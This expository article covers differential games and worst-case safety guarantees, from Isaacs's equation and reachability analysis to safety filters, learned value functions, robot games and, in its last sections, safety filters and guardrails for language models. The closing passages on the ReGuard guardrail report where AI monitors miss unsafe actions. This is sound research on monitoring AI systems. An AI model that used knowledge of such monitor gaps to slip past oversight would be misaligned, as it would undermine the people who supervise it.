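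The proof must handle value functions with kinks, where there is no slope to put into Isaacs's equation. Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions had just introduced a way to do this, called a viscosity solution. Wherever a smooth function touches the value function from above, the smooth function's slopes must satisfy the equation as an inequality, and wherever one touches it from below, they must satisfy the opposite inequality. Under standard assumptions, only one function meets both requirements. The upper and lower values solve two versions of Isaacs's equation, with the minimum and maximum in opposite orders. Isaacs's condition makes these equations identical, so the upper and lower values must be equal.

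A bound of √h is weak, since cutting it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many steps. Bokanowski and Warin (2024), in *Representation results and error estimates for differential games*, improve it to a constant times h when the dynamics split into one part for each agent, as in pursuit games, and some convexity assumptions hold. Cutting the bound by a factor of ten then takes only ten times as many steps.

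These theorems are about zero-sum games. In general-sum games, the limit can depend on how the agents play each stage. *Noncooperative Differential Games* approximates a continuous-time game by a sequence of static games, and finds that different solution concepts for the static games lead to different solutions for the continuous-time game.

The effect of moving first at each stage can disappear, however, as the steps get shorter. In the two-step shared-hazard game, the leader at each step has a cost of 0.103 and the follower 0.195. If we treat the actions as rates and divide the same two units of time into twenty steps, the costs are 0.137 and 0.149. As the steps shrink further, both costs tend to 1/7, or about 0.143, which is also the limit of the feedback Nash cost. The follower can offset only a little of what the leader does in a very short step, so the leader gains little by moving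 first. By contrast, a leader bound to a plan for the whole game has a cost of 0.091 at every step length.

### Reacting without a next step

The instruction "agent 1 sees agent 2's action and then responds" is clear in discrete time, but in continuous time there is no next moment at which to respond. Suppose agent 1 copies agent 2's current action, while agent 2 chooses −1 if agent 1's current action is positive and 1 otherwise. No pair of actions satisfies both rules.

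Rules that use only the state avoid this loop. However, Bernhard explains that many games can be solved only with rules that jump from one action to another, and the differential equation may then have no solution, or several. For example, if an agent moves right at speed 1 when x ≤ 0 and left at speed 1 when x > 0, no path can continue from x = 0, because the agent must move right at x = 0 but left as soon as x > 0.

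Robert Elliott and Nigel Kalton gave what is now the usual way out of the first problem in 1972. Only one agent has a strategy, and the other simply has a function of time. A strategy α for agent 1 turns agent 2's whole course of action v into a course of action α[v] for agent 1. It is non-anticipative if, whenever two courses v and v′ are the same up to time t, α[v] and α[v′] are also the same up to t. Agent 1 can therefore use agent 2's past and present actions but not its future ones. With β as the corresponding strategy for agent 2, the two values are

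lower value = inf over α, sup over v, of J(α[v], v),

upper value = sup over β, inf over u, of J(u, β[u]).

("Inf" and "sup" are the minimum and maximum, or the limits the agents can approach if no minimum or maximum is reached.) The formula for the lower value now starts with the minimising agent, the reverse of the static formula, because agent 1 chooses how to react instead of what to do. In the running-cost example, agent 1 achieves 0 with α[v] = v. Agent 2 can guarantee 1 by choosing −1 whenever u is positive and 1 otherwise, so the gap is the same as in discrete time.

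In 1984, Lawrence Evans and Souganidis proved that the value function is a viscosity solution of Isaacs's equation, as *Viscosity solutions and programmed iteration method for Isaacs equation* recounts. According to Bernhard, the definitions of the value then all agree if Isaacs's condition holds.

A non-anticipative strategy is still awkward to build, because it needs the opponent's current action. Nikolai Krasovskii and Andrei Subbotin developed an approach closer to what a machine can do. The agent observes the state at certain times, chooses an action and holds it until the next observation, while the opponent may do anything in between. Because the agent's action is constant between observations, the state's path always exists, even if the agent's rule is discontinuous. The value is what the agent can guarantee in the limit as observations become more frequent.

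An agent that commits to a plan for the whole game in effect takes one very long step. Zhou, Ding and colleagues use this in *Efficient Algorithms for Open-Loop Reach-Avoid Games* to bound the value of games in which an attacker tries to reach a target without being caught by a defender. If the attacker can reach the target in a certain time even when it commits first, it can do so whatever the defender does, without observing the defender on the way. That time is one bound on the value, and having the defender commit first gives a bound from the other side. When the two bounds are equal, they give the value of the feedback game, but they can be far apart. In the final-cost example above, they are 1 and 0, while the continuous-time value is 0.

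### Why most software uses discrete time

Discrete time suits digital controllers, which measure and act at intervals, and learning methods, which train on records of each step. It also makes strategies easier to calculate. In continuous time, the best action depends on the slope of the value function, so Bernhard warns that a numerical method can approximate the value well and still give poor strategies. In discrete time, an agent can compare the values of the states its possible actions lead to.

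Bokanowski and Warin prove that in discrete time the second mover can do just as well with a rule based on the current state and the opponent's current action as with a non-anticipative strategy, which can use all the opponent's actions so far. Such a rule suits neural networks because its input stays the same size throughout the game.

Still, the software has to let one player move second. Bokanowski and Warin choose the agent trying to reach the target, who sees the disturbance before acting. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) works in continuous time and gives the disturbance this advantage instead, through a non-anticipative strategy. Under Isaacs's condition, the two conventions agree as the time step shrinks to zero. With a finite step, or without the condition, the first may overstate what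 a real controller can achieve. Few controllers can see a gust of wind before responding to it, so a safety guarantee should let the disturbance move second.

### Between samples

A rule that is optimal in continuous time can perform worse when a controller applies it at intervals. In the final-cost example, one such rule for agent 1 is to push at full strength towards zero, or in either direction if the state is already zero. If agent 1 observes the state only every h units of time, this rule can overshoot, and agent 2 can add to the overshoot, so the state may end up 2h from zero, for a cost of 4h². A rule that pushes less hard when the state is within h of zero guarantees a cost of at most h².

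Failures can also occur between the times when the software checks for them. Bokanowski and Warin's continuous-time cost includes the worst violation of a constraint at any moment, but their discrete-time cost counts only violations at the sample times. Suppose two cars approach each other at a combined speed of 20 metres per second and the planner checks their positions every half second. They move 10 metres relative to each other between checks, so in the plan they could pass through each other without overlapping at any check.

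Adding a margin at each check keeps the gap large enough between checks, if we know how fast it can change. If the gap changes by at most s per unit of time and the checks are h apart, it can fall at most sh/2 below the average of its values at two successive checks, because it has to shrink and grow again within one interval. Requiring a gap of at least d + sh/2 at every check therefore keeps it at or above d throughout. With s = 20 metres per second and checks every tenth of a second, the extra margin is 1 metre.

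### Delay

A delay gives the opponent time to act before the agent can respond. Qian shows in *Topics in differential games* that a game with delayed information may have no value, even if the same game without the delay has one. Under Isaacs's condition, the upper and lower values converge to the value without delay as the delay shrinks to zero.

The final-cost example illustrates both results. Suppose time is continuous and both agents see the state d units of time late. Agent 2 can push during the last d units, when agent 1 sees the push too late to respond, so the lowest cost agent 1 can guarantee is d². Agent 2 cannot guarantee a cost above 0, because if agent 1 knew agent 2's rule, it could work out every action in advance and match it. If agent 1 also samples the state only every h units of time, the lowest cost it can guarantee rises to (d + h)². Faster sampling therefore helps little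 once the delay is much longer than the sampling interval.

In the hazard game, delay also raises the factor that links the defender's guaranteed cost to the total squared disturbance. This factor was 1 with feedback and T with a fixed plan. If the defender sees the hazard d steps late, the smallest factor is d + 1, because the defender cannot respond to the adversary's last d + 1 additions in time.

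On the road, reaction delay increases the safe distance between cars. Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, one behind the other, and can brake equally hard. If the rear car reacted instantly when the front car braked, any gap would be enough, because both cars would slow down together. If sampling, computing and applying the brakes take half a second in total, the rear car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow, so it needs a gap of more than 10 metres.

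## How is a safety guarantee written as a game against the worst case?

The two cars in the last example could brake equally hard. If the front car can brake harder, the rear car needs more room even if it reacts instantly. The extra room depends on the hardest braking the rear car has to be ready for. We can treat this as a zero-sum game between the rear car and a worst-case front car, but the agents' costs are no longer sums over time.

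### The worst moment counts

In a sum of costs, a good step can make up for a bad one. A car that stays 50 metres from every obstacle for an hour and then hits a wall still has a large average distance from obstacles. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that many learning methods have this weakness because they limit the expected total of a safety cost, and so satisfy the constraint only on average.

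A safety game instead scores a path by the smallest value that a safety margin g(x) takes along it. The designer chooses g to be negative in every failure state. For example, g could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the smallest acceptable distance. The agent maximises the score and the adversary minimises it. (In terms of costs, the agent minimises the largest value of −g.) The value V(x) is the highest score that the agent can guarantee from state x, and the safe set contains every state where V(x) ≥ 0.

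The smallest margin from now on is either the current margin or the smallest margin from the next step on, whichever is lower. In discrete time, this gives the recursion

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u, min over w, of V(f(x, u, w)) },

where u is the agent's action, w is the adversary's and f gives the next state. The adversary sees u before it chooses w.

Suppose the hazard now grows by half at every step if nobody acts. The defender can remove up to 1 per step, the adversary can add up to 0.25, and failure means a hazard above 2. The margin is therefore g(x) = 2 − x, and if both agents act at their limits, the next hazard is 1.5x − 0.75. From 1.6, the hazard rises to 1.65, 1.725, 1.84 and then 2.006. We can calculate V by starting with V = g and repeatedly applying the recursion. Each application extends the guarantee by one step. After three applications, the value at 1.6 is still 0.16,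 but after the fourth it is −0.006.

The safe set ends at 1.5, where the defender can only just stop the hazard from growing. Between 1.5 and 2, nothing has failed yet, but the adversary can make failure certain. An action that violates no constraint now may lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

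### The continuous form

In continuous time, making g the final cost and solving Isaacs's equation is not enough to guarantee safety. As Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) explain in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, the margin is then checked only at the final time, so an aircraft could fly through another and still count as safe if it came out the other side before then.

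Their solution is to let the adversary slow the system down or stop it. The adversary chooses an extra number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the dynamics, and can freeze the system at 0 as soon as a failure occurs. It will choose 0 whenever further motion would raise the value, and 1 whenever motion would lower it. Isaacs's equation then becomes

−∂V/∂t = min{ 0, max over u, min over w, of (∂V/∂x) f(x, u, w) }, with V(x, T) = g(x).

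Because of the zero, V never rises as we work backwards from T. So if the adversary can force a failure from a state within five seconds, that state also counts as unsafe over ten seconds.

Mitchell and colleagues tested their numerical method on a problem with an exact solution, in which one of two identical aircraft tries to get close to the other. The largest error was about one grid cell. They then applied the method to about 1,600 cases from the air traffic control centre for northern California and Nevada, where aircraft must stay five nautical miles apart. It identified every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

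Letting the adversary move second makes the mathematical formulation conservative, but the numerical method is not necessarily so. Mitchell and colleagues note that the method is designed to give the most accurate approximation, so its errors can make the result either too cautious or not cautious enough.

### Reaching a goal safely

Many tasks also require the agent to get somewhere. A drone with a failing battery has to land, and hovering at a safe distance from everything does not help. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, study games of this kind. Let r(x) be positive inside the goal. The score is then the best value, over all possible arrival times, of the smaller of r on arrival and the smallest g up to that point. The recursion becomes

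V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ r(x), max over u, min over w, of V(f(x, u, w)) } }.

The agent must be safe now and either be at the goal already or be able to continue safely towards it. In the hazard example, a defender that starts at 1.5 can avoid failure forever but can never bring the hazard down. From 1.4, it can get the hazard below 0.5 in six steps, whatever the adversary does.

A system may also have to combine such tasks, for instance reaching a charging station before noon and then staying clear of people. Hirsch and colleagues show that avoid and reach-avoid problems are both special cases of a more general task, which adds a set of acceptable states at the final time. They also show that some sequences of tasks reduce exactly to this general task.

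### How much room does a following car need?

Suppose that two cars travel at 30 metres per second, one behind the other. The follower can brake at up to 6 m/s² and reacts without delay. It needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. The gap it needs depends on what we assume about the leader:

| Assumption about the leader | Distance the leader travels while the follower stops | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
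| Holds its speed | More than 75 m | 0 m |
| May brake at up to 8 m/s² | 56.25 m | 18.75 m |
| May stop instantly | 0 m | 75 m |

In the middle row, the worst the leader can do is to brake fully at once, and the follower's best response is to do the same. For a gap s, follower speed v and leader speed z, the value is

V = s − max{ 0, v²/12 − z²/16 }.

Each of the three gaps is correct for its own game, but the mathematics cannot establish which game matches what will happen on the road. If the leader hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, a follower 18.75 metres behind will still be travelling at about 26 metres per second when it reaches the wreck. If rain halves the braking of both cars, the required gap doubles to 37.5 metres.

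The guarantee also assumes that the follower knows the gap and both speeds exactly. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, point out that a controller working from an estimate may react only after the true state has become unsafe. A fixed extra margin works poorly because the estimation error changes as the robot moves. They therefore include the estimate's uncertainty in the state and treat surprising measurements as moves by an adversary with limited power. In simulation, this almost eliminated the collisions that occurred when the controller treated its estimate as exact. But the result limits the probability of failure only at each instant, so a 1% chance at each instant could add up to a much larger chance over an hour's journey.

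### From a safe set to a safety filter

A safety filter sits between a controller that pursues the task and the machine itself. At each step:

1. The task controller proposes an action.
2. The filter works out the worst next state that the adversary could produce if the machine took that action.
3. If V is at least zero there, the filter lets the action through.
4. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the fallback, which is the action with the highest worst-case V.

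If the machine starts in the safe set, and V and the assumed limits are correct, it never leaves the set. The fallback always exists because the recursion implies that the agent's best action keeps V from falling. The task controller can be anything, including a neural network that nobody fully understands.

Suppose the follower is 22 metres behind the leader, both are driving at 30 m/s, and the filter checks every tenth of a second. If the follower holds its speed while the leader brakes fully, V will be 0.25 metres at the next check, so the filter allows this. If the follower accelerated at 2 m/s² instead, V would be −0.76 metres, so the filter brakes at the full 6 m/s², although milder braking or none would have been enough. Rao and colleagues object to this kind of switching because the interventions are jerky when a task controller keeps pushing against the boundary, which is especially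 unwelcome when a person is sharing control.

A control barrier function gives a smoother filter. This is a function h that is negative in every failure state and for which the agent always has an action that satisfies

min over w of h(f(x, u, w)) ≥ β(h(x))

wherever h(x) ≥ 0. Here β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0. If β(h) = 0.9h, for example, the margin may shrink by at most a tenth per step. The filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that meets this condition, so it begins to correct the controller well before the boundary and increases the correction gradually.

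| Filter | Smallest gap at which the follower may hold 30 m/s | Response at 22 m to a request to accelerate at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the fallback if V would be negative | 21.75 m | Brake at 6 m/s² |
| Closest action that keeps V ≥ 0 | 21.75 m | Accelerate at 0.5 m/s² |
| V may halve at each step | 24.75 m | Brake at 2.7 m/s² |
| V may fall by a tenth at each step | 48.75 m | Brake at 5.3 m/s² |

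The last filter brakes hard at 22 metres, but it would normally have started slowing the car gently at almost 49 metres. Smoother braking requires the driver to keep a larger gap.

Engineers often design h by hand, and it usually covers only part of the safe set. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove that V itself is a valid control barrier function on the whole safe set if β(h) never exceeds h. Some action always keeps V from falling, which guarantees a fallback, and that action also meets the weaker condition. The researchers tested both kinds of filter on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, using a learned value function and an adversary trained to make the robot fail. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the barrier filter, in 38% with the switching filter and in 16% with no filter. Both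 filters would be safe with an exact value function. The switching filter probably did worse because it intervenes only at the boundary, where a small error in V can cause a failure.

Other filters check only that a prepared backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt, would still be safe after the proposed action, without computing V. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such filters by the set of states in which each does not override the task controller. In the car example, full braking is also the best response, so a filter that used it as the backup would not intervene unnecessarily. If swerving were safer than braking, the same filter would intervene more often than necessary.

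### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An adversary that may add 0.25 to the hazard at every step can do so forever, but real disturbances are often large and brief, like a gust of wind. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) therefore limits the disturbance's total effort over time instead of its size at each moment. It fixes a fallback strategy and calculates the least total effort a disturbance would need to cause a failure. The filter switches to the fallback when this number falls to the assumed limit.

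In the hazard example, suppose the adversary may add 0.5 in total, all at once or over several steps. Its best choice is to add everything immediately, while the hazard has the most time to grow. The defender is then safe from any hazard up to 1.67, compared with 1.5 when the adversary could add 0.25 at every step. The safe set is larger even though a single addition can be twice as big. In simulation, So and colleagues' filter was as safe as the most cautious worst-case filters they tried, and it intervened less. But wind has no fixed budget, so the total disturbance may exceed any set limit on a long enough journey.

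Some of the guarantee's caution comes from letting the adversary vary quantities that hardly change. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if the adversary controls an uncertain parameter, such as a vehicle's weight, the game allows that parameter to jump from one value to another at any moment. A designer can narrow the adversary's options by predicting what other drivers will do, but the guarantee then fails if the prediction is wrong.

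### More than two agents

A car on a motorway has many neighbours, but the game has only two sides. Treating all the neighbours as one adversary means the car has to prepare for a coordinated attack by drivers who are trying to avoid a crash. In dense traffic, there may then be no safe state. Putting them all on the car's side instead makes the guarantee depend on every one of them cooperating.

The usual compromise is to solve a separate two-agent game against each neighbour. This can fail when avoiding one agent means hitting another. Suppose the follower from the earlier example is 20 metres behind the leader, and a third car is 5 metres behind the follower. All three drive at 30 m/s, and the third car can brake at no more than 5 m/s², so it needs 90 metres to stop. If the leader brakes fully, the follower must stop within 76.25 metres to avoid hitting it. To avoid being hit from behind,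 the follower must travel at least 85 metres before stopping. It can easily meet either requirement alone, but it cannot meet both.

The same thing happens in pursuit games, where two pursuers can together defeat an evader that neither could defeat alone (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2023, *Multiplayer reach-avoid differential games with simple motions*). The paper also describes games in which checking small groups is enough. When faster pursuers defend a straight goal line in a plane and everyone can turn instantly, at most two pursuers determine any point on the boundary between winning and losing. In three dimensions, with a flat goal boundary, the maximum is three. Cars cannot turn instantly, so these results do not apply to them directly.

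Traffic can also be organised so that fewer conflicts arise. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe air corridors in which drones fly in platoons, so a drone rarely has to deal with several others at once. In another scheme, each drone has a priority and plans around those with higher priority, as the aircraft in Branch and Play did. Each plan reserves enough space and time for the drone to cope with wind and one hostile intruder. For three vehicles without such a structure, a central program can use the solutions of the two-vehicle games to decide which vehicle should avoid which. Bansal and colleagues report a proof that this keeps all three safe, and a simulation with eight vehicles.

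Without a central coordinator, a robot can at least combine the pairwise limits in one plan. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Manifold-constrained Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Motion Planning*, do this for robot arms that share a workspace. Each arm looks for a movement that keeps its worst-case value against every other arm above a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the most evasive action it can. This fallback is sensible, but a set of two-agent games cannot guarantee that it will work.

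### Why grids stop at about five or six dimensions

The standard way to compute V is to store its value at every point of a grid and work backwards in time. With 81 points along each axis, a system with three state variables needs about 530,000 values. One with six needs about 280 billion, and storing a single copy takes more than a terabyte of memory. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues described four or five dimensions as slow but feasible. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) still puts the practical limit at fewer than six.

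Sometimes the problem can be reduced to fewer dimensions. Two aircraft have six state variables, two position coordinates and a heading each, but only their relative position and heading matter for a collision, which leaves three. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that split a system into smaller parts and solve these separately. This gave exact results for one quadrotor model with six state variables and another with ten. If the parts still affect one another, treating that influence as a disturbance keeps the guarantee but makes the safe set smaller.

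### Learning the value function

Neural networks avoid the grid. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network to estimate V from a state and a time. The training program picks states and times at random, calculates the network's slopes there and puts them into the continuous-time equation. It then adjusts the network to reduce the residual, which is the mismatch between the equation's two sides. Training starts near the final time, where V equals g, and gradually moves backwards in time. According to Paudel and Borquez, the computing resources needed depend mainly on how complicated the value function is, not on the number of state variables.

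The residual alone can be a weak guide in high dimensions. A later version for one agent adds estimates of V from simulated paths. As *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes, the network trains first on these estimates, then on the estimates and the equation together, and finally in a phase that reduces false positives. Teoh and colleagues extended the method to games. Their program, MADR, tries many sequences of actions for one agent while the other follows the strategy implied by the current network, and keeps the best result. It then swaps the roles, so the network learns from both sides.

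ISAACS, which Kai-Chieh Hsu, Duy Nguyen and Jaime Fisac introduced in 2023, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a controller and an adversary against each other in a simulator, so it does not need the equations of motion. Teoh and colleagues warn that this kind of training can be unstable. MAGICS, a 2024 successor from the same research group, addresses the instability by treating the training as a leader–follower game.

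Reinforcement learning also has to change the recursion, because the original one can have false solutions. If the margin never falls below −10, for example, then V = −10 everywhere satisfies it. We avoided this in the hazard example by starting from V = g, but a learning program starts from arbitrary guesses. Rao and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a discount factor γ below 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u, min over w, of V(f(x, u, w)) }.

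This version has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. But it gives less weight to later failures, so it can only raise the value. With γ = 0.5, the hazard of 1.6 has a value of +0.3, even though the adversary can force a failure in four steps. Programs therefore have to move γ close to 1 as training proceeds.

Teoh and colleagues compared the methods on a chase between two wheeled robots with six state variables in total, few enough to solve the game on a grid.

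| Method | Share of states it calls unsafe | Captures from 100 narrowly safe starts |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7.51% | 10 |
| MADR | 7.82% | 17 |
| DeepReach | 4.60% | 71 |
| ISAACS | 0.37% | 60 |

In the last column, each method controls the evader and the grid solution controls the pursuer. ISAACS missed almost all the unsafe states. Its reported overlap with the correct answer is still 0.928, because the figure measures overlap on the safe region, which covers most of the space. Even the evader using the grid solution was caught in 10 of the 100 runs, starting from states the grid solution had classified as safe.

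Larger problems have no exact answer to compare with. In simulations of a quadrotor with 13 state variables flying in wind, MADR was safe in 98.9% of runs and ISAACS in 86.6%. Teoh and colleagues also trained MADR for a two-drone chase with 20 state variables, and flew it on real drones. They leave formal guarantees to future work.

### What a learned value no longer guarantees

An exact value function proves that a state is safe, but a learned one only gives an estimate. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) explains that the residual is never exactly zero everywhere, and that its sign determines whether the network is too cautious or classifies unsafe states as safe. DeepReach penalises both errors equally, so its training does not favour the cautious one.

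ConDR trains its network toward a residual shifted slightly, by ε, to the cautious side. The network's structure also keeps V from exceeding the current margin g. Without a further term in the training objective, the network would meet these requirements by classifying every state as unsafe. Givens and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the shifted problem would never classify an unsafe state as safe, and would understate V by at most ε times the remaining time.

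The methods were tested on the two-aircraft game, with both the three relative variables and the six original ones. The collision columns show how often a filter failed against an adversary trained with DeepReach when the game started from a truly safe state.

| Method | Unsafe states called safe, 3 variables | Collisions, 3 variables | Unsafe states called safe, 6 variables | Collisions, 6 variables |
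|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 21.5% | – | 16.0% |
| DeepReach | 0.22% | 4.0% | 1.23% | 9.8% |
| MADR | 2.66% | 17.2% | 1.96% | 11.3% |
| ConDR | 0.09% | 0.4% | 0.06% | 7.8% |

With six variables, ConDR misclassified fewer than one unsafe state in a thousand, but its filter still allowed a collision in about one run in thirteen. One possible reason is that a filter uses the slope of V to choose its evasive action, and a network can get the sign of V right at a state but the slope wrong.

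A check after training could restore the guarantee. If the residual exceeded zero by no more than δ anywhere, the true unsafe set would lie within the states where the learned V is at most δ times the time horizon, and the filter could use that value as its threshold. But nobody can test every state. Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 combinations of state and time and concluded with 99.9% confidence that the bound holds for 99% of all combinations. It may not hold for the other 1%, and an adversary can steer the system there.

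## How have worst-case safety methods performed with people and language models?

The learned filters in the previous section faced simulated adversaries whose abilities the designers had chosen. A person's abilities are harder to specify. On a playing field, they are at least limited by how fast the person can run, but a conversation has no such physical limit. Researchers have now tried safety filters in both settings.

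### A touchdown game

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, study a game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. The robots start at opposite ends, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a collision, the robot that was moving towards the other faster is at fault.

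Their method, S2C, separates staying safe from winning:

1. Train a safety filter against an adversary, using MAGICS, the successor to ISAACS. Touchdowns don't count at this stage.
2. Train the playing strategy with the filter in place, so that it learns from the results of the filtered actions.
3. Keep the same filter during real games.

Four baseline methods learn to play and to stay safe at the same time. One ends a training game at the first violation, one subtracts a penalty for each violation, and two (constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method) limit the expected number of violations. Wu and colleagues also tested each method with S2C's filter added after training, for a total of eight baselines. Each pairing of methods played 3,900 simulated games.

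| Training method | Games won | Games without a violation | Won, filter added later | Without a violation, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter after training made every baseline safer but did little to improve its win rate. In a second version of the game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, adding the filter after training cut the early-termination method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%, while S2C's was 77.5%. Wu and colleagues explain that the baselines keep proposing actions that the filter has to correct because they never learned to work with it. S2C's advantage therefore seems to depend on training with the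 filter.

They also estimate each strategy's exploitability, which is how far below the value of the game its result can fall against the strongest possible opponent. S2C's strongest opponent in the tournament won 11 more games per hundred than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 more for the baselines' strongest opponents. These figures are lower bounds, because an opponent trained to beat a particular strategy might do better than any in the tournament.

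Even S2C had a violation in one game in ten. The paper counts a collision as a violation by both robots, so the opponent may have caused some of these.

### What the theorem assumes

Wu and colleagues prove that if both robots have perfect filters, a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game restricted to safe strategies. A perfect filter allows every action that keeps the robot in its safe set whatever the opponent does, and replaces any other action with one that meets this condition.

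The proof is by contradiction. If a robot could gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game, it could make the same gain in the filtered game, because the filter would leave that strategy's actions unchanged. The filtered game would then not have been in equilibrium.

The theorem covers only opponents that also stay safe, so it doesn't rule out an opponent gaining from an unsafe strategy. Suppose a reckless dash for the line wins 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a fall. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the dash averages 0.8, while equilibrium play between equal robots averages 0. The tournament is somewhat reassuring because four of the baselines had no filter and could take such risks.

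The rules must also assign fault to exactly one robot when both violate a constraint. Otherwise both could lose because of the same collision, and the game would not be zero-sum. Comparing the robots' speeds is enough to decide fault on the field, but on a road, fault can depend on who had right of way.

Both robots must start in their safe sets, which may be small or even empty. The definition excludes every collision, including those the opponent causes. In an enclosed space, a pursuer can eventually corner an equally fast target if both can turn instantly. The theorem also requires a perfect filter, but the tested filter is learned. Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem.

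### Ten trials against a person

The researchers then had a real robot play against a person on the field. Each method controlled the robot for ten trials as attacker and ten as defender, with a time limit.

| Training method | Touchdowns as attacker | Safe trials as attacker | Successful defences | Safe trials as defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
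| Penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The defender with a perfect safety record stayed safe by wandering passively across the field, and it never stopped the person. The person reached higher average peak speeds against S2C than against any other method, so by that measure S2C faced the hardest test. S2C had also trained only against simulated robots, so the person's tactics were new to it.

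These results are promising, but S2C's lead over early termination is only one or two successes in ten, which could easily be due to chance. The hardware trials also didn't include the baselines with a late filter, so they don't show whether training with the filter matters against people. Trackers on both the robot and the person gave the filter much better information than it would have in a crowd.

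### A conversation as a safety game

In *Human-AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac model a conversation between a person and an AI system as a game of the same kind. Its state has three parts: the world s, the AI's internal state z, and the person's internal state p, which includes beliefs and intentions. Let a be the AI's action, such as a sentence, and h the person's, such as a reply or a purchase. At each step,

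next s = f_S(s, a, h),

next p = f_P(p, a, h, o_P),

next z = f_AI(z, a, h, o_AI),

where o_P and o_AI are what the person and the AI observe of the outside world. The AI has direct access only to z, so the safety analysis uses z alone. For a chatbot, z could be a language model's encoding of the conversation so far.

Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as meeting the person's critical needs at all times. They distinguish needs from values, which an AI can trade off against one another in its objective. Injury and financial ruin violate needs, so avoiding them is a constraint. Let the margin g(z) be negative whenever the AI's information indicates that such a violation may have occurred, and let H(z) be the set of actions the person might plausibly take. The value is

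V(z) = max over the AI's strategies, min over the person's allowed strategies, of the smallest future g,

and z is again safe if V(z) ≥ 0. As in robust control, the adversary is fictitious, so the model does not assume that the person is hostile. The corresponding form of Isaacs's equation is

V(z) = max over a, min over h in H(z), of min{ g(z), E[V(f_AI(z, a, h, o_AI))] },

where E is the average over what the AI might observe next.

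In the main example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the child may take a metal one and put it in the microwave. Telling the child to take a microwave-safe bowl avoids the danger. Whether the shorter instruction is unsafe depends on H(z). The chatbot can mention metal later if the child always waits for the next message, but it has to give the warning now if the child might go ahead alone.

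A one-step model cannot represent this delay. *Safety Game* (2025), for instance, treats each exchange as a single game in which the AI assigns a probability to each candidate reply without knowing whether the user will misuse it. This works for a request that is either innocent or malicious, but not for a harmless instruction that becomes dangerous two messages later.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a filter can keep the AI out of the failure set whatever the person does within H(z), provided the filter correctly predicts whether its fallback will work. However, this guarantee covers only the AI's encoding, z. If a chatbot's encoding does not capture the distress a remark has caused someone, g stays positive and the guarantee still holds, even though the person has been harmed.

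Averaging over observations in the equation also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a reply leads to V = 3 with probability 0.9 and V = −1 with probability 0.1. The average is 2.6, so the reply passes, even though it leads to unavoidable failure one time in ten. A true worst-case guarantee would take the minimum over observations as well.

### From refusing to recovering

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind for language models in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Most existing guardrails classify a model's output and block it if it looks unsafe. Pandya and colleagues point out that blocking can itself be dangerous, for instance if the model is steering a car towards an obstacle.

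The guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model with one billion parameters that learns through reinforcement learning to estimate V and choose a fallback action. The margin depends on what happens in the simulated world, not on how the text looks.

| Task | State | Margin | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car | Encoded text describing the car's surroundings | Distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge | Steer left, right or straight |
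| Shopping | Encoded text of the web page | Budget minus the total in the cart | Remove an item |
| Advising a driver | Encoded text describing the car's surroundings | Distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge | A sentence of advice |

ReGuard's equation maximises over the AI's actions but has no adversary, so ReGuard does not solve a game. Pandya and colleagues note that a version robust to every world consistent with the AI's information would need an adversary.

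In the steering task, ReGuard's fallback reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it drove the whole way, compared with 85.2% for a controller with direct access to the car's true position. The best general-purpose language model, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5% of runs, though this is weak evidence about newer models or longer reasoning. ReGuard's monitor was overconfident. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which ReGuard's own fallback then failed to recover.

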